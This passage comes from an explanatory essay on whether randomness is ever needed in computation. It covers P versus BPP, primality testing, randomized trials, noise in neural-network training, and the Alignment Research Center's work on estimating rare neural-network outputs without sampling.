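Generating an input from a short description may also take a very long time. Li and Vitanyi's proof finds the slowest input by running the algorithm on every input of the given length, which no natural process is likely to do. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) studies a version of the prior that limits computing time. Under an unproved but plausible assumption, Antunes and Fortnow showed that this version covers every distribution from which a reasonably fast program can draw samples. A program could easily generate a sorted list within such a time limit.

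A bad input that must be tailored to one particular 32-bit seed takes about 32 more bits to describe, which makes it roughly four billion times less likely under the prior. One reader objected that practical generators add almost no complexity because they start from a seed of only 16 to 32 bits, but this understates their value.

### P and BPP

The string problem counts only how many bits an algorithm reads. Nobody knows whether randomness can also make an infeasibly slow computation feasible. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that deterministic algorithms can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error on every input. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer can make that chance arbitrarily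 small.

Steinhardt argued that if randomness were never useful, a proof that P equals BPP should be easy, yet researchers have failed to find one for decades. The convexity argument comes close to such a proof. There are 2^*n* inputs of *n* bits, and repeating the algorithm enough times brings its chance of error on each below 1 in 2^*n*. A random choice of bits then gives fewer than one wrong answer on average across all the inputs, so at least one choice gives none. A program with those bits built in is deterministic and correct on every input of that length. But nobody knows a fast general way to find the bits, and each input length may need different ones.

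Checking every possible choice of bits would take far too long. A pseudorandom generator with a 30-bit seed has only about a billion possible outputs, so a program could try them all and take the majority answer. This works if the algorithm behaves almost the same on those outputs as on truly random bits. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that if some problem solvable in exponential time needs exponentially large circuits, then good enough generators exist and P equals BPP. A circuit is a fixed network of logic gates for inputs of one length. Most experts believe such problems exist, so they expect P to equal BPP.

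Aaronson expects this too, and described himself as an enthusiastic derandomizer who thinks the work is hard. Steinhardt observed that a proof will probably come from better pseudorandom numbers rather than from careful reasoning about which inputs are likely.

Randomness would still be useful in practice even if P = BPP were proved, because P allows any polynomial slowdown. Suppose a randomized algorithm has a billion possible seeds and takes a million steps on an input of length *n* = 1,000. Running it on every seed takes 10¹⁵ steps, a polynomial slowdown of *n*³. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the running time would go from a thousandth of a second to more than 11 days.

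Researchers solved several related problems in 2026. In June, five researchers showed how to solve bipartite matching extremely fast on many parallel processors without randomness. The problem is to pair off two groups whose members will accept only certain partners. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, called it a central problem in derandomization, open since the 1980s. In October, OpenAI proved that randomness adds nothing when memory is very limited. If a randomized algorithm can solve a yes-or-no problem with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, so can a deterministic one. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, lists this result among 372 solved problems.

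P versus BPP appears to be still open in December 2026. A proof that the two differ would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) explains the reason, a theorem placing BPP low enough in a hierarchy of harder problems that P = NP would imply P = BPP. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

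A proof of equality would probably need strong lower bounds on circuits. In November, Anthropic proved one for algebraic circuits, which add and multiply numbers. The proof shows that a certain polynomial needs circuits larger than any polynomial size. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called it the year's most important complexity result so far. But Impagliazzo and Wigderson's theorem requires an exponential bound for circuits made of logic gates.

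### Cases without an enemy

Randomness can also help when nobody is hostile and everyone knows the whole situation. In Steinhardt's example, a seller values an object at $800, and a buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500, so no ordinary price works. If the buyer instead pays $450 for a 50% chance of getting the object, each gains $50 on average. The convexity argument assumes that the environment responds only to an algorithm's output, but here the buyer responds to the procedure and would not pay $450 if the seller were certain to keep the object.

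The two copies who win $10 only by giving different answers break the same assumption. In 2008, a commenter gave a larger example, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's Luring Lottery, where the prize is $1,000,000 divided by the number of entries. Suppose 100 players all reason identically. If each sends one entry, the prize is $10,000. If nobody enters, nobody wins. If each enters with a probability of 1%, the average payout is about $487,000.

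A defender of Yudkowsky's principle can reply that the coin only gives the players different inputs, and that any other known difference would work better. Two copies in rooms numbered 0 and 1 could each state their room number and win every time. The reply is correct, but the puzzle allows no such difference.

The absent-minded driver, a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997, needs only one person. A driver passes two exits that look the same and can't remember at the second whether there was a first. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and driving past both 1. A driver who always leaves gets 0, and one who never leaves gets 1. If the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, the average is:

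4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

The convexity argument fails here at an earlier step, because the lottery includes a deterministic strategy that the driver could not have chosen instead. That strategy, continuing at the first exit and leaving at the second, is worth 4. It requires knowing which exit is which, but independent coin tosses produce it 2/9 of the time.

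## Attempts to do without randomness

If Yudkowsky is right, anyone who understands why randomness improves an algorithm should be able to find a deterministic method that does even better. Researchers in several fields have looked for such methods and often found them, though the deterministic methods tend to need more computation than the random ones they replace.

### Primality testing

The usual way to test whether a large number *n* is prime uses a second number, called a base. A program raises the base to certain powers and checks the remainders after dividing by *n*. A prime passes this test with every base, while an odd composite (non-prime) number fails with at least three quarters of them. For example, 2,047 (23 × 89) passes with base 2 but fails with base 3.

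As Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena recount, Gary Miller turned a check of this kind into a deterministic polynomial-time test in 1975, but had to assume an extended form of the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rabin soon removed the assumption by choosing the bases at random. In 2002 Agrawal and colleagues found a deterministic polynomial-time test that needs no unproved assumption.

Miller's test no longer depends on an unproven hypothesis either. PrimePages' *Miller's test* explains that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, checking every base below 2(ln *n*)² is enough. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the computer checks that confirmed the proof.

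The random version is still much faster. Miller's test has to check about a million bases to confirm a 1,024-bit prime. A program that checks 40 random bases does about 1/25,000 of that work, and a composite number has less than a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of passing. The 2002 test is slower than Miller's.

The deterministic method is better for small numbers. Mathematicians have verified that no composite number below 2⁶⁴ passes with all of the first twelve primes as bases, so a program that uses those twelve never makes a mistake in that range. But a fixed list is risky when someone else supplies a larger number. In 1995 François Arnault constructed a 397-digit composite number that passes with every prime base below 307.

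### Randomized trials

Steinhardt gave randomized trials as an example of randomness helping even without an adversary. Suppose a city wants to know whether a job training programme raises earnings. If the keenest applicants get the places, they may earn more later because they were keen. Random assignment breaks the link between getting a place and being keen, and does the same for factors that nobody has thought of. Steinhardt argued that without it, experimenters would have to model every such factor, and that people often run experiments because they know little about the subject.

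A commenter replied that an ideal reasoner would use everything it believed about the applicants to choose the most informative assignment. Suppose there are four applicants and two places, and that without the programme the applicants would earn $10,000, $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. Putting the lowest and highest earners in one group gives both groups an average of $25,000. The other two ways of dividing them leave gaps of $10,000 and $20,000 between the groups. With a random split, the estimate of the programme's effect would therefore be too high or too low by an average of $10,000, while the chosen split would avoid this error. How well the chosen split works in practice depends on the accuracy of the earnings forecasts.

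In 2016 the economist Maximilian Kasy used the same convexity argument to prove that an experimenter who has a prior and wants the smallest expected error never needs to randomize. Kasy also proposed ways to compute a good assignment from what the experimenter already knows about the participants.

In 2020, Abhijit Banerjee, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues considered an experimenter who also wants to persuade sceptics with different priors. For any deterministic assignment, some sceptic can believe that it favours one group, and a larger sample doesn't remove that doubt. Banerjee and colleagues proved that randomizing is best when the sample is large and the experimenter gives enough weight to persuading the sceptics. They also studied a common compromise, in which the experimenter draws several random assignments and keeps the best balanced one. More draws weaken the protection against sceptics'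 doubts, but only very slowly, so the better balance from a moderate number of draws seems worth the loss.

### Noise in neural-network training

Yudkowsky suspected that noise in neural networks makes up for some other fault. In modern training, much of the noise comes from adjusting the weights at each step using a small random batch of examples instead of the full set. This saves computation, and many researchers came to think that the noise also helped networks do well on new data.

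In 2021 Jonas Geiping and colleagues tested whether a network could be trained as well without random batches, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. A network trained with small random batches classified 95.7% of new images correctly. When they used all 50,000 training images at every step and kept the number of passes through the data the same, accuracy fell to about 75%. Training ten times longer raised it to 87%, and limiting the size of each step raised it to 94%. They then added a penalty that reproduced an effect theorists had attributed to the randomness of small batches, and accuracy returned to 95.7%.

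This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted. Once researchers had an explanation of what the noise did, they could get the same benefit without it. But the deterministic batches only matched the random ones and needed much more computation, and the networks still started from random weights.

In 2023 Nikhil Vyas and colleagues studied training in which a network sees each example only once, which is roughly how developers train large language models. They found that the noise from small batches did not help networks do better on new data, and that small batches were useful only because they saved computation.

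### ARC's matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling*, a November 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), quotes Yudkowsky's principle in a footnote and describes a research programme built on a similar intuition. ARC is a nonprofit that works on making powerful AI systems safe, and one of its aims is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. The obvious method is to run the model on random inputs and count how often that happens, but an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ would take about 10¹⁸ runs to appear once.

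ARC's example is a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who has studied the model and knows that the conditions are independent can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Roughly a million samples will give a crude estimate of each probability, so this method needs about 3 million samples, while sampling the catastrophe directly would need about 10¹⁸. If the conditions were not independent and always held together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

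ARC doesn't expect savings like this everywhere. Its matching sampling principle conjectures that some method that avoids sampling can estimate a network's average output as accurately as sampling can in the same time, if the method is given a short explanation of the network's structure. The explanation may be about as long as the list of the network's weights. It is written for an algorithm, and people may find it incomprehensible.

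The formal version lets part of the input, *c*, set a question and leaves the rest random. Write *μ*(*c*) for the true average output on question *c*, *σ*²(*c*) for the variance of the outputs and *G*(*c*) for the estimate. For every tolerance *ε*, the method must satisfy:

time ≤ constant × (time for one run of the network) ÷ *ε*²

average over *c* of (*G*(*c*) − *μ*(*c*))² ≤ *ε*² × average over *c* of *σ*²(*c*)

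Sampling achieves this with 1/*ε*² runs, or 10,000 runs if *ε* is 0.01. For a yes-or-no output that is yes half the time, the variance is 1/4, so the typical error of an estimate from 10,000 runs is 0.005.

ARC introduced the questions to close a loophole. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could contain the answer. But the second condition is weaker than what sampling provides, because sampling has a small expected error on every question, while ARC's method needs a small error only on average across the questions. With the numbers above, a method that was exactly right on 39,999 questions and completely wrong on one would still pass, even though an adversary would choose the one it gets wrong. ARC says it can't require accuracy on every question, since a question might encode an arbitrary computer program and the explanation can't cover every such program in advance.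 So the principle stays on the average-case side of Yudkowsky's dispute with Aaronson.

### What counts as avoiding sampling

ARC also requires the method to be "mechanistic", a term it has not formally defined. A mechanistic method reasons from the network's structure instead of assuming that a few tested inputs represent the rest. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, but a hundred tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic method would count those hundred inputs as 1 and all the others as 0, unless it had an explanation of why the tested and untested inputs should be alike.

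A mechanistic method may still choose at random which cases to examine, as Michael Winer explains in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. His example scores each number below 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, then asks for the average score. A sampler that checks 1,000 numbers will typically miss by about 0.03. A mechanistic method can presume that the scores behave like independent coin flips, so it starts with an estimate of 0 and barely changes it after 1,000 checks. If that presumption is right, the true average is about 0.00003 from 0, and the mechanistic estimate is about a thousand times closer to it than the sampler's.

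ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that anything sampling can detect must have a cause. A circuit with 100 input bits might seem likely to output 1 half the time but really do so 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that different parts of the circuit share inputs. For example, a rule that multiplies probabilities as if they were independent gives (*x*₁ and *x*₂) and (*x*₂ and *x*₃) a 1 in 16 chance of being true. The real chance is 1 in 8 because *x*₂ appears twice, and an explanation can include that fact.

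Alternatively, only the first 10 bits may matter, and the circuit may happen to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then needs to identify those 10 bits, and the method can check every combination. If it has time to check only 512, it can assume that the rest are evenly split, and its expected squared error is then about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give. As with Yudkowsky's lock, some of the gain comes from never checking the same combination twice. ARC promises only to match sampling in general because of cases like this, where nothing about the unchecked combinations can be predicted.

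### Half-spaces and random networks

ARC began with problems in which everything is random, so they need no explanation. One is to find the probability that a random direction lies on the correct side of several random flat boundaries, all passing through the same point. With two boundaries, the probability depends only on the angle between the perpendiculars pointing to their correct sides, and is 1/4 for 90° and 1/3 for 60°. With many boundaries, there is no simple formula. ARC's method adds them one at a time, and after each it replaces the result with a simpler polynomial to keep the calculation manageable.

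ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, a 2026 update, extends the approach to counting the solutions of random logic formulas. On both problems, the methods roughly match or beat sampling, ignoring logarithmic factors in running time. They do worse on the permanent of a random matrix of zeros and ones, which is the number of ways to pick a 1 from every row without using any column twice.

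The strongest result concerns neural networks with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each layer of an MLP multiplies its inputs by weights and then applies a simple function to each result, commonly one that changes negative numbers to zero. If a single neuron with that function receives inputs from a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

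Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and don't quite follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues describe these inputs with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with averages, variances and correlations between pairs of neurons and goes on to relationships among three or more. Their algorithm approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running any inputs through the network. Tracking higher-order cumulants takes longer but reduces the error if the network is wide enough.

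For a network with *n* neurons in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to reach a squared error of about *ε*². Wu and colleagues proved that their fastest version needs only *n*/*ε*². The proof covers polynomial functions, a fixed number of layers and growing width, and it requires *ε*² to be no larger than about 1/*n*. It also averages over random weights, so it gives no guarantee for a network designed to defeat the method.

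In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues measured computation by counting arithmetic operations. Their programs spend most of their running time on small extra steps that add little to this count, a problem they expect better engineering to fix.

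The advantage was largest for rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. That many samples would usually include no such event. This matters for ARC's original purpose, although the rare event here was only an unusually high output from a random network.

Wu and colleagues also used the algorithm to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, with no sampled inputs. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random batches. They suggest this may be because the accuracy guarantees apply only to random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

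### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the problem to outsiders. Contestants received the weights of random networks and had to estimate the average outputs on a fixed computing budget. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* admits that ARC's own methods break down as networks get deeper. ARC allowed any method but strongly expected the best possible ones to avoid sampling entirely.

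In the first phase, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The networks in that phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. For the second phase, the organizers made them 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. In both phases, the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of each network. The first phase offered $50,000 in prizes, and the second, which closed on 17 October, offered $100,000.

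But many of the strong first-phase entries did not use ordinary random samples. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey written with the help of a language model, describes several that used carefully arranged sets of points. One arrangement, called a Kerdock set, combines many groups of perpendicular directions so that every pair of directions from different groups is equally close to perpendicular. A team called Puffi found that independent random points had 2.36 times the squared error of a Kerdock set.

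The same team built an estimator that used no samples. Its squared error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order cumulant method but almost eight times that of a Kerdock set on the same 30 networks.

These figures come from contestants, not the organizers. They support Yudkowsky's view more than ARC's. Well-chosen points beat random ones, just as evenly spaced offsets beat random noise in the rounding example. At least one entry, however, also rotated its whole set of points at random. Averaging over chosen points still relies on the assumption that the other inputs behave like the chosen ones, which ARC wants to avoid. The result doesn't refute ARC's conjecture, because a better mechanistic method may exist.

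### Finding the explanations

Trained networks pose a further problem, because training gives them structure that a method for random networks doesn't take into account. ARC assumes that a short explanation of this structure always exists, but someone still has to find it. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from running it. A network scrambled this way might have an explanation that nobody could recover from the weights.

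ARC therefore hopes to build the explanation during training, while the structure is forming. In this version of the principle, producing the explanation may take about as long as training, which would roughly double the total time. By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the final set of weights.

Winer uses AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, to show why a short description may not be enough. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight in the network, so together they describe it completely. But learning anything from that description requires repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but quicker to run. He concedes that ARC doesn't yet fully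 understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".
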